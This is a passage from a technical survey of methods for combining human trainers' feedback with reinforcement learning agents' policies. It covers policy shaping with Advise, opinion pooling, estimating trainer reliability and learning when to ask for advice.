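Multiplying the policies also works poorly when either one is overconfident. Suppose the agent gives right a probability of 0.99, but the choices it makes with that much confidence are correct only 70% of the time. One approval of left at C = 0.8 then raises left's probability from 0.01 to 0.04, whereas a calibrated agent would have raised it from 0.30 to 0.63. Griffith and colleagues present Advise as having a single parameter, C, but they also tuned their learner's exploration parameter to correct its overconfidence, using 0.5 in one game and 0.0001 in the other.

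Some agents do not compute the probability that an action is best. Cederborg and colleagues combined the labels with ordinary Q-learning, in which the agent chose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). The temperature τ sets how much the agent explores and need not reflect how likely the agent is to be right. Multiplying such a policy by (C/(1 − C))^Δ has the same effect as adding τ × log(C/(1 − C)) to the action's value for each net approval, which is action biasing with a weight that depends on the temperature. At their settings of τ = 1.5 and C = 0.7, each net approval would add about 1.3 points to the action's value in a game where winning is worth 500.

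A probability of zero is the most extreme form of overconfidence. If either policy assigns zero to an action, the product is also zero, and no amount of evidence from the other policy can change that. At C = 1, a single approval of left permanently rules out right, so Griffith and colleagues require C to be strictly between 0 and 1. The agent's own policy can also contain zeros if it estimates probabilities by counting how often each action comes out highest across samples, and left never does. If each policy assigns zero to the action the other prefers, both products are zero and can't be rescaled into probabilities.

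A very small probability is nearly as strong. If the agent gives left a probability of 0.001, three approvals at C = 0.8 raise it only to 0.06, and it takes five to raise it above one half. This is reasonable if the agent has walked both ways hundreds of times, but it is a serious fault if the low probability comes from one bad experience on the left and a badly chosen learning rule.

Sometimes the designer wants a veto. Plisnier and colleagues use one when they let orders force an action, and they suggest that the second policy in the product could also be a backup policy that stops the agent from doing something undesirable.

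### Averaging instead of multiplying

The general problem is how to combine several people's probabilities for the same possibilities into one set, which statisticians and philosophers call opinion pooling. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the solutions and compiled an annotated bibliography in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Two of the standard solutions are averages with weights that add up to one. A linear pool takes the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales. With two actions, the logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the log-odds, whereas multiplying the policies adds them.

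Here is how the three compare at the junction, with equal weights in both pools. All the figures are probabilities for left.

| Agent | Trainer | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

In the second row the trainer has no information. Both averages still move the agent towards one half, while the product leaves its estimate unchanged. An average avoids this only if the designer lowers the trainer's weight whenever the trainer is unsure. *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) includes such a rule for combining two trained policies. It is a linear pool in which the second policy's weight shrinks as its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities, rises. If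 we scale entropy so that a coin toss has a value of 1, the rule gives 0.30 in the second row and about 0.44 in the first.

The third row shows the clearest difference between multiplying and averaging. When two sources agree, an average can't be more confident than the more confident source, but a product can. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this "synergy". Their rule of thumb for people who learn each other's opinions is the same two-option formula that Advise uses, and they argue that synergy is a reason to prefer it. If two people have reached 70% by separate routes, each has evidence that the other lacks, so together they have more evidence than either has alone. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), multiplying opinions about an objective chance in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

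Whether multiplying is desirable depends on where the opinions came from. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend it when each person's information is private, and recommend logarithmic pooling when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth.

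Suppose a new observation at the junction doubles the odds for left. If only the agent makes it, the product doubles the combined odds, as it should, while an equally weighted logarithmic pool multiplies them by only √2, or about 1.4, and so loses part of the evidence. If the agent and the trainer both make the observation and revise their opinions, the combined odds should still only double. The logarithmic pool doubles them, but the product multiplies them by 4 because it counts the observation twice. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules always handle private evidence correctly. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* shows that, given some further technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool works for shared evidence.

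A human trainer and a learning agent usually have partly overlapping information. Both see the same maze, but the trainer also knows about mazes in general, and the agent knows what the rewards were. A designer who suspects an overlap could reduce one policy's influence on the product by raising that policy to a power between 0 and 1. *PrefPoE* (2025) uses a similar factor, but its second expert is a network that learns which actions are worth exploring, rather than a person.

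The policies in *PrefPoE* are normal distributions over continuous actions. Their product is narrower than either one, and its mean is the average of their means, weighted by how precise each distribution is. This is sensible when the two policies roughly agree, but it can fail when they conflict. If the agent's policy is centred on steering 10 degrees left and the trainer's on 10 degrees right, each with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, their product at full weight is centred on straight ahead with a standard deviation of only 3.5 degrees. The agent is then more confident in the compromise than either side was in its own plan. This happens because a bell-shaped distribution can't express "left or right, but not the middle".

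Control sharing avoids such compromises, but it never uses both sources for the same decision. Suppose a junction has three exits. Based on its experience, the agent gives left a probability of 0.02, and straight ahead and right 0.49 each. The trainer's labels give right a probability of 0.02, and left and straight ahead 0.49 each. Multiplying the two policies gives straight ahead a probability of 0.92, because it is the only exit that neither source has almost ruled out. If a coin toss determines which policy chooses, the agent goes straight ahead only 49% of the time. Griffith and colleagues make the general criticism that control sharing cannot use information from both sources at once, even with a perfectly chosen weight.

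### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, on a 5×5 grid, the agent had to eat two food pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, on a 4×4 grid, it had to cross a road with two moving cars and two water hazards. In both games, the agent received 500 points for winning, −500 for losing, and −1 for every time step.

The trainer was a program that gave labels with a chosen frequency L and consistency C, based on the best action a person had marked beforehand for every state. The researchers compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, each added to the same Bayesian Q-learning agent. They tuned the other three methods by hand for perfect feedback and then kept those settings. Their learning curves are averages over 500 runs of 300 episodes each.

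The table gives each method's gain in total reward over the agent without a trainer, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. In the ideal case, the trainer labels every action correctly (L = 1, C = 1). In the moderate case, the trainer labels half the actions and is correct 80% of the time (L = 0.5, C = 0.8).

| Method | Pac-Man, ideal | Frogger, ideal | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
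|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise was clearly the best with perfect feedback, and also in Frogger with moderate feedback. In Pac-Man with moderate feedback, action biasing gained almost twice as much as Advise. Griffith and colleagues attribute this partly to action biasing giving the labels more influence than was warranted, which in this case pushed the agent towards the goal without doing harm.

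That result is awkward for Advise, which is designed to give advice exactly the right weight. A possible explanation is that Advise combines beliefs correctly, but the agent's score also depends on how it acts on them. An agent that goes left with a probability of 0.63 still goes right more than a third of the time, and a method that overweights decent advice reduces such detours.

Overweighting is risky, though. The researchers tried two further conditions, one with rare but correct labels and one with constant labels that were barely better than chance (C = 0.55). Over all eight experiments, Advise never fell more than slightly below the agent without a trainer. Action biasing and reward shaping each fell further below it once, and control sharing did three times. Control sharing's worst result was −2.87, in Pac-Man. The paper's text attributes this result to the barely reliable labels,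 although the table lists it under the settings for the rare but correct ones. The text is more plausible, because in these experiments a single label gave the feedback full control over that action, and this influence took 1,000 time steps to fade. With labels at C = 0.55, the agent would have spent most of its time following noise.

In a separate test, Griffith and colleagues varied how many points action biasing assigned to each label. In Pac-Man, 1,000 points per label helped when feedback was moderate but badly hurt performance at C = 0.55, where the best value was zero. So the best value depends on C too, but there is no formula for calculating it from C.

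They then enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars, where the simulated trainer had to cover 33,360 states, and trained the agents for 50,000 episodes with moderate feedback. Advise still learned faster than the agent without a trainer. The other three methods, with their settings from the small game, made almost no difference. Their influence faded on a schedule suited to a game the agent could learn in 300 episodes, so it ran out long before the agent could learn the larger one. New settings might have helped, but someone would have had to find them by trial and error. Advise needed no change because C describes the trainer, not the game.

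The conditions in these experiments favored Advise. The simulated trainer made independent mistakes, and Advise received the correct value of C except in one test that used a wrong value. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers subtracted 10 points from all but one so that the assumption of a single best action would hold.

### Several good actions and real trainers

If we don't assume that only one action is best, approval of left is no longer evidence against right, since both may be good. Cederborg and colleagues used this version, in which the first formula above gives each action its own probability of being good. An action without labels gets 0.5. The agent then multiplies its policy by these probabilities.

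At the junction, one approval of left at C = 0.8 now raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.41 instead of 0.63. Further approvals cannot raise it above 0.46, because they can at most double the factor for left, from 0.5 to 1. To make the agent prefer left, the trainer has to disapprove of right, and a single disapproval is enough. In their reply to the NIPS reviewers, Griffith and colleagues acknowledged that assuming a single best action lets the agent learn more from each label. They added that a trainer who approves of several good actions will still make those actions more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly.

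Real trainers do approve of several actions. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge videos of Pac-Man on two boards, then trained agents for 1,000 games with each person's labels. They also trained agents with labels from a simulated trainer, which marked an action in the same videos as wrong whenever it differed from one policy that always won. The agents' average scores on the two boards were 426 and 354 without a trainer, 444 and 372 with the simulated trainer, and 462 and 413 with the volunteers. The researchers had expected the simulated trainer to do better than the volunteers, but its labels discouraged other good ways of winning.

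The volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time. Advise treats silence as no evidence, but the agents did better when they counted it as approval. This may not hold elsewhere, because the play in the videos was better than random, and approving of everything in them also worked better than disapproving of everything.

People can also guide an agent by telling it what to do instead of judging its actions. Krening and Feigh (2019) tested this in *Newtonian Action Advice*, where people gave an agent spoken instructions. They report that their method can earn more reward than policy shaping and frustrate people less.

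### From tables to neural networks

Advise counts labels separately for every state, which does not work for a robot arm whose joint angles vary continuously, because the arm will hardly ever be in the same state twice. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaces the counts with a neural network that learns from the labels to predict the probability that each action is good. The training formula includes C, so labels are not treated as completely reliable. The agent then multiplies these predictions by its own policy as before.

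Wei and colleagues worried that the network would memorize the trainer's mistakes, so they limited its predictions to a range around 0.5 that narrows over time. When the range is 0.2 to 0.8, for instance, the labels can raise one action's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of four. This prevents vetoes, except at the very beginning, when the range is still 0 to 1.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to reach a target, with another trained agent as the trainer. They set C to its true value each time and averaged the results over 100 random settings to see how the method would do without careful tuning. With entirely correct labels, the agent collected about 16% more reward over the course of training than one without a trainer. With 75% correct labels it collected about 4% more, and with 60% it collected 2% less, but neither difference was statistically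 significant. A competing method that did not take C into account collected 6% less with 60% correct labels, which was a statistically significant loss.

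## Judging how reliable the trainer is

Advise needs a value for C before the trainer has given any labels, and nobody knows the true value for a real person. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of using a wrong value. Their simulated trainer labelled half of the agent's actions in Pac-Man and Frogger and was correct 80% of the time, while they set C in Advise to 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0.

With an assumed C of 0.55, the agent learned hardly any faster than one without a trainer. Each approval should have multiplied the odds by 4, but Advise multiplied them by only 1.2, so it left most of the information in the labels unused. Assuming a C of 1.0 sped up learning in both games. At that value, the agent follows the majority of labels in a state, whatever its own estimates are. This probably helped both for the same reason that overweighting decent advice helped action biasing and because the trainer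 commented so often that correct labels soon outnumbered wrong ones.

When feedback is rare, a state may only ever get one label. If that label is wrong, an agent that assumes feedback is always correct (C = 1.0) will stick to the wrong action. Griffith and colleagues warn of this but still recommend using the "closest overestimate" of the true value of C.

That recommendation is hard to follow, because choosing a value slightly above C requires knowing C. An error of the same size also has a larger effect when C is near 1. If the true C is 0.80 and the designer assumes 0.85, each approval multiplies the odds by 5.7 instead of 4. If the true C is 0.94 and the designer assumes 0.99, the factor is 99 instead of 16. An underestimate only wastes some of the trainer's advice, so it is the safer error for an agent that receives few labels and can learn from a reward.

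The worst error is to assume a value of C on the wrong side of 0.5. An approval from a trainer with C = 0.2 should divide the odds by 4, but an agent that assumes 0.8 multiplies them by 4. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, found that such errors severely reduced the agent's rewards in Pac-Man. Erskine and colleagues later compared a fixed value of 0.8 with a value that the agent estimated during training, for trainers whose true C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The estimating agent did well with all four, but the best result came from the fixed value when the true C was 0.8.

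### Slips and misconceptions

C, the probability that a piece of feedback is correct, does not distinguish between a trainer who presses the wrong button by accident and one who is wrong about the junction. At C = 0.8, three approvals raise even odds that an action is right to 64 to 1 if the trainer's mistakes are independent slips. If all three approvals come from the same belief, they count as only one, and the odds rise to just 4 to 1.

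Most trainers probably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose a trainer has the right belief about 90% of junctions and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. A label is then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The odds that an approved action is right are 4.6 to 1 after one approval and 8.9 to 1 after three, and no number of approvals raises them above 9 to 1. Advise with C = 0.82 would compute odds of about 95 to 1 after three approvals.

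Asking a trainer the same question twice can show how often they slip, but not whether they hold a misconception. A person who means to press one of two buttons but hits the other 10% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whether their belief is right or wrong.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about people who rate language models' answers. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the designer meant something else. Repeat tests do catch people with no settled opinion, such as one who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

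Averaging ratings doesn't necessarily cancel out the effect of inconsistent raters. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the other half, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is not yet known whether removing them leads to a better model, and the consistent raters could share a misreading.

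People also change their labels on purpose. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had fixed in advance. They tended to approve of a middling performance if the dog had behaved badly before, and to disapprove of the same performance if it had not. A repeat test would count this as unreliability, although the participants were judging improvement. The same habit may partly explain why 50 people in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different moments of a game.

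### Known answers and later rewards

To detect a trainer's misconception, a designer has to compare the trainer's labels with an independent source. The most direct check is to have the trainer label test cases whose best action is already known. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for people whose labelling drifts over time.

A short test gives only a rough estimate of C. If a trainer gets 16 of 20 cases right, the estimate is 0.8, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the right factor for an approval could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 11. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), estimates of raters' reliability averaged 0.646 in one dataset, and some fell below 0.4. Those low estimates came mainly from people who had labelled only a few examples. If Advise used them as C, it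 would reverse the meaning of these people's labels because it had too little data about them.

When a reward defines success, the agent can instead check the trainer's old labels against its own experience. This can reveal even errors caused by the trainer's misconceptions, but the agent can judge the labels at a junction only after it has learned to handle that junction without help. The check is therefore useful mainly for judging the trainer's advice about other places. It is possible only very late when rewards are rare, and not at all when the trainer defines success.

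### Agreement among trainers

Several trainers can be checked against one another without any known answers. Suppose trainers 1 and 2 answer the same yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, A₁₂, satisfies

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2C_1 - 1)(2C_2 - 1)$$

With a third trainer there are three such equations and three unknowns, so the agreement rates determine the reliabilities:

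$$(2C_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

For example, agreement rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 fit C values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 equally well, because three trainers who are usually wrong agree with each other as often as three who are right at the same rates. The agent needs other information to tell which group it is dealing with.

*Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) describes a system that estimates how reliable each trainer is, assuming that more than half of them do better than guessing. After each action, the system combines the trainers' verdicts and treats the likelier answer as correct. It then raises its trust in the trainers who gave that answer and lowers its trust in the rest, with larger changes when the result was clear-cut. At first it combines verdicts by adding up the trust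 behind each answer, because multiplying probabilities is risky while the trust scores are still guesses. It shifts towards multiplication as evidence builds up.

This mixture was nearly always more accurate than majority voting, weighted voting or multiplication alone in a test with 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 questions, each answered by about five trainers. Voting did slightly better when all the trainers were equally reliable and were right less than 75% of the time, because there were no differences in reliability to learn. Guo and colleagues also trained agents in a grid world using only the trainers' verdicts as reward. With five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, the agents came about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% with a single trainer.

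All of this assumes that trainers make mistakes independently. If most of them hold the same misconception, they will agree, and the system will lower its trust in the trainers who are right. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, warns that groups of similar experts can agree closely while amplifying the biases they share.

### Agreement with the agent

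With a single trainer and no test cases, the remaining thing to compare the labels with is the agent's own policy. Yamagata and colleagues use it to extend Advise to several trainers of unknown skill. For each trainer and each action in a state, the agent estimates

$$C_{\text{new}} = \frac{P \times \text{approvals} + (1-P) \times \text{disapprovals}}{\text{approvals} + \text{disapprovals}}$$

Here *P* is the probability that the action is the best one, given this trainer's labels, the current estimate of C and the agent's own policy. The agent repeats the calculation until the result settles, then averages the results over the states it visits to get one C per trainer. When it chooses an action, it multiplies the evidence from all the trainers. If a trainer with C = 0.9 approves of left and one with C = 0.6 disapproves, the odds that left is best rise by a factor of 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6.

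Yamagata and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers. The trainers' C values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and each trainer labelled a fifth of the actions. The agent's estimates of C converged to the true values for all eight. It learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and faster than an agent that assumed a C of 0.8 for every trainer. In separate runs with one trainer, a trainer with a C of 0.2 helped about as much as one with a C of 0.8.

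But the method is circular, since the agent uses its own estimates to judge the trainer who is supposed to correct them. At the junction, the agent gives left a probability of 0.3 and the trainer approves of left. Starting from C = 0.5, the formula gives C = 0.3, and the value of C that best fits this single label is 0. If the trainer had approved of right, the best fit would have been 1. So with one label per state, the average of the best-fit values over many states is roughly the rate at which the trainer and agent agree.

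For a trainer with C = 0.9, that rate falls as the agent's own choices get worse, so the agent underrates the trainer most when it most needs help. If the agent's preferred action is the best one 95% of the time, the agent and trainer agree in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases. If the agent is right 60% of the time, they agree in only 58%, and the agent gives a factor of 1.4 to an approval that should have a factor of 9. If the agent is right 40% of the time, they agree in 42%, and the agent starts doing the opposite of what a highly reliable trainer recommends.

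Yamagata and colleagues reduce this danger by computing the average with more weight on states that have more labels and on states where the agent's action values are larger. If those values start at zero, they are small early in training, so the novice's judgments have little influence. The researchers acknowledge that this works only if the values start near zero, and even then a large value may be inaccurate.

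Better calibration would help more. If an agent knows it is right 60% of the time and it agrees with the trainer 58% of the time, it can calculate that the trainer's C is 0.9. But if the agent is right only half the time, it can't learn anything about the trainer from how often they agree, even if it knows its own accuracy exactly.

Erskine and colleagues use the agent's policy only as a starting point, then jointly estimate the best actions and each trainer's reliability. Feedback from one good trainer can then corroborate another's, even when the agent's own policy is poor. Their simulated trainers had C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3.

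A low estimate of the trainer's reliability can also mean that the reward function doesn't match what the trainer wants. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the system should then check the reward function as well as the trainer.

### What silence means

Human trainers often say nothing, and C does not cover silence. Cederborg and colleagues tried to control what their volunteers meant by it. After a first round with open instructions, they told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that Pac-Man would take it to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the first-round videos.

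The instructions didn't help. Agents had averaged 462 and 413 on the two boards with labels given under the open instructions. When volunteers believed silence meant approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371, perhaps because the instructions told them to press the approval button only if they were sure the action was the best one. When they believed silence meant disapproval, the scores were 459 and 410. Even then, agents learned more if they counted silence as approval.

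A designer could treat silence as a third kind of label and measure how often it follows good and bad actions. If a trainer stays silent after 40% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, silence doubles the odds that an action was good. If the two rates are equal, silence gives no information about the action. Counting silence as full approval at C = 0.7, the value Cederborg and colleagues used, multiplies the odds that the action was good by 2.3.

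The right factor can change during training. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stopped approving once the agent seemed to have learned the task. Silence late in training may then mean that the trainer is satisfied, or just tired.

### Advice with a stated degree of doubt

Each piece of advice can also come with its own estimate of the trainer's reliability. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, do this with subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. A base rate *a* gives the probability to assume without any evidence, and the opinion's probability is *b* + *a* × *u*. Someone who knows nothing about one of four actions has *u* = 1 and *a* = 0.25, which gives a probability of 0.25. Someone with good evidence that the chances are even has *b* = *d* = 0.5, which gives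 a probability of 0.5.

Advisors rate squares of a grid from −2 to +2, and the system turns each rating into an opinion and fuses it with the agent's policy. Dagenais and David's fusion rule looks complicated, but they convert the agent's probabilities into opinions with no uncertainty, and the rule then reduces to

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{b+u}{d+u}$$

This is multiplication, as in Advise. In the paper's example, an advisor warns about a hole with *u* = 0.5, so *b* = 0 and *d* = 0.5. This halves the odds of stepping into it, so the probability drops from 0.25 to 0.14 before rescaling. For the strongest ratings, an uncertainty of *u* has the same effect as a label from a trainer with C = 1/(1 + *u*), so an advisor who is completely certain can veto an action. The conversion also assigns no uncertainty to an untrained agent's initial probabilities, so the formalism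 represents the advisor's ignorance but not the agent's.

Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, tested the method on a frozen lake of 144 squares, a fifth of which were holes. An agent without advice reached the goal about 698 times in 10,000 attempts. The table shows the average results when a person gave advice on 10% of the squares before training began.

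| Uncertainty *u* | Equivalent C for the strongest ratings | Times the agent reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 9,768 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 8,538 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 3,489 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1,126 |

From *u* = 0.6 upwards, the improvement over the agent without advice was no longer statistically significant. Dagenais and David conclude that guidance helps at low to moderate uncertainty. However, the advisor was one of the researchers, who knew the whole map, and the experimenters set *u* themselves, so the advice did not get worse as *u* rose. The experiment therefore repeats Griffith and colleagues' underestimate in another form, measuring how much good advice an agent loses by doubting it. It can't show how well the method handles advisors who are unsure because they lack information.

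In the 2024 work, the system could also calculate *u* from the distance between the advisor and the square in question. People then don't have to put a number on their doubt, and the same person's advice can have more weight for some squares than for others.

### Reliability that varies with the situation

A single C can match the trainer's average accuracy and still be wrong in every situation. Suppose a Pac-Man trainer is correct 95% of the time in empty corridors and 50% of the time near ghosts, and half the labels come from each. With C set to the average, 0.725, Advise multiplies the odds that an action is optimal by 2.6 for every approval. It should multiply them by 19 in the corridors and ignore the trainer near ghosts.

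*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) describes this difficulty for agents that learn from several teachers, each of whom may know only some parts of a task. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, but leave that for future work. Separate estimates require more data, since two hundred test cases spread over ten kinds of situation leave twenty for each, too few to tell a C of 0.6 from one of 0.9 with confidence.

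Letting a trainer's estimated skill vary by state doesn't always help. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), which estimates people's skill from their demonstrations of a task, found that it improved results in only one of four sets of experiments, the one whose task required several different skills.

A designer can reduce the data needed to judge a trainer's reliability by predicting it from a feature of the situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) infers from people's choices how many steps ahead they plan, and lets that number vary by state for the same person. An agent could use such a model to give less weight to advice where the person probably looked only a step or two ahead and the consequences come later, though the paper does not test this.

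In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers and give each choice its own weight. A second language model estimates how likely it is that a known bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, explains the choice. The weight is close to 1 when bias seems unlikely and falls towards 0 as it becomes more likely. The estimate depends on which answer the person chose, so a choice that avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps full weight.

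In the main test, simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the same weight for every choice gave the correct answer only about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. Lowering all the weights equally didn't help, because the biased choices were still in the majority. Models trained with separate weights gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time.

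The gain depended on how accurately the second model identified each bias. Where it was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed weights. For the four biases it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point. Horter and colleagues also say that letting a model discount people's explicit choices could be paternalistic. They respond that they do so only for errors that psychologists have documented in long-running experiments.

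## Using the agent's confidence to decide when to ask and when to comply

A trainer who chooses when to comment will often comment on things the agent already knows. An agent that can ask for advice can save its questions for when it needs help, and the obvious rule is to ask when it is unsure.

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that asks for advice when its own estimates are uncertain. Its neural network ends in several output layers, called heads, each of which estimates the value of every action. The heads start from different random weights, so their estimates differ in unfamiliar states and move closer together as the agent gains experience. In each state, the agent computes the variance of the heads' estimates for each action and averages it over the actions. If the average is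 above a fixed threshold and advice is still available, the agent asks a demonstrator and takes the action the demonstrator suggests.

The experiments used a grid world with holes, where the demonstrator followed the optimal policy, and the video game Pong, where the demonstrator was a previously trained agent. In Pong, the learning agent's heads estimated the value of each state instead of each action, and the agent measured its uncertainty by the variance of those estimates. The comparison agents received advice either at random times or when the demonstrator saw a large gap in value between the best and worst actions. Asking when uncertain tied for the best result in the grid world and was clearly best in Pong. The agent that did so also used less advice in both, because it stopped asking once its heads agreed, while the other agents used their whole allowance.

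Researchers still use this rule. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a version that measures uncertainty only for the action the agent intends to take, because an expert might need to correct that action.

### What a confidence threshold leaves out

Da Silva and colleagues assume that the demonstrator does significantly better than a random policy. They need some assumption like this because a threshold on the agent's uncertainty does not depend on how good the advice will be.

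Suppose an agent asks a human whenever it is less than 80% sure, and always follows the answer. In one state, the agent is right 55% of the time and the human 50%, so asking lowers the agent's chance of being right by five percentage points. In another state, the agent is right 90% of the time and the human 99%. The agent doesn't ask, although asking would prevent nine mistakes in every hundred decisions. If the agent loses 100 points for each mistake, following the human's answer saves it 9 points on average, so it should ask if the penalty for asking is 2 points but not if it is 10.

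In machine learning, this problem is known as learning to defer. A model either classifies a case itself, such as an X-ray, or passes it to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a training method that, with enough data, leads to the best possible rule: defer if the expert is more likely than the model to be right about this particular case. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a cost *c* for asking, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. The model should then defer if

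$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) - P(\text{model is right} \mid x) > c$$

where *x* is the case at hand. With several experts, according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), the model should compare itself with whichever expert is most likely to be right about that case.

A fixed confidence threshold is a special case of this rule. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) notes that it amounts to assuming the expert's accuracy is known and the same everywhere. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 80% acts as if the human were right 80% of the time in every state and asking carried no penalty.

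Jitkrittum and colleagues study chains of models in which a small model can pass a case on to a larger one. They show that the small model's confidence is enough to decide when to pass a case on if the larger model's error rate is the same for every case, but can fail if the larger model is a specialist. A human trainer can be a specialist too. Suppose a trainer is right 99% of the time in the north of a maze and 50% in the south, while the agent is right 80% of the time in the north and 60% in the south. An agent that asks where it is least confident will ask in the south and lose ten percentage points of accuracy there, although asking in the north would have gained it nineteen.

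Confidence can also mislead when the outcome is partly random. If a coin toss decides which way is better each time the agent reaches a junction, neither the agent nor the trainer can be right more than half the time. An agent that asks whenever its chance of being right is low will keep asking there forever. The variance that Da Silva and colleagues use largely avoids this problem, because with enough experience the heads should agree that both directions have the same average value.

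When some mistakes are worse than others, the agent should decide whether to ask by comparing expected losses rather than accuracy. Suppose the human is right 99% of the time and asking a question carries a penalty of 1 point. At one junction, the agent is 60% sure of the way, and a wrong turn loses 1 point. Asking saves 0.39 points on average, which is less than the penalty, so the agent should not ask. At another junction, the agent is 95% sure, but a wrong turn leads down a flight of stairs and loses 100 points. Asking there saves 4 points on average, so the agent should ask even though it is more confident.

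### Asking for advice without handing over the decision

In learning to defer, the expert's answer is final, but an agent can also ask for advice and then make the decision itself. According to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), a decision-maker should acquire a piece of advice only if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. In the paper's example, a bank uses two models to screen transactions for fraud. The bank can pay for the account's recent history, which may help one model recognize a normal purchase, or for a report on the customer's device, which may help the other detect misuse of the account. The same advice can therefore be worth different amounts to different decision-makers.

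We can apply this condition to the junction where the agent gives left a probability of 0.3 and right 0.7. Suppose the better direction is worth 1 point and the other nothing. Without advice, the agent goes right and expects 0.7 points. It can also ask a trainer with C = 0.8 and combine the answer with its own estimate by multiplication, as in Advise. The trainer says "left" with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the agent then goes left and is correct with probability 0.63. The trainer says "right" with probability 0.62, and the agent then goes right and is correct with probability 0.90. The agent therefore expects 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.90 = 0.80 points if it asks, which is 0.1 more than without advice.

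If the trainer's C is only 0.6, the answer "left" raises the probability of left to 0.39, and the agent still goes right. Asking therefore has no value for this decision, even though the agent is far from sure, because no answer would change what it does. In general, when there are two actions and the trainer and agent make independent errors, the value of an answer is C minus the agent's own chance of being right, or zero if that is negative. Learning to defer uses the same comparison.

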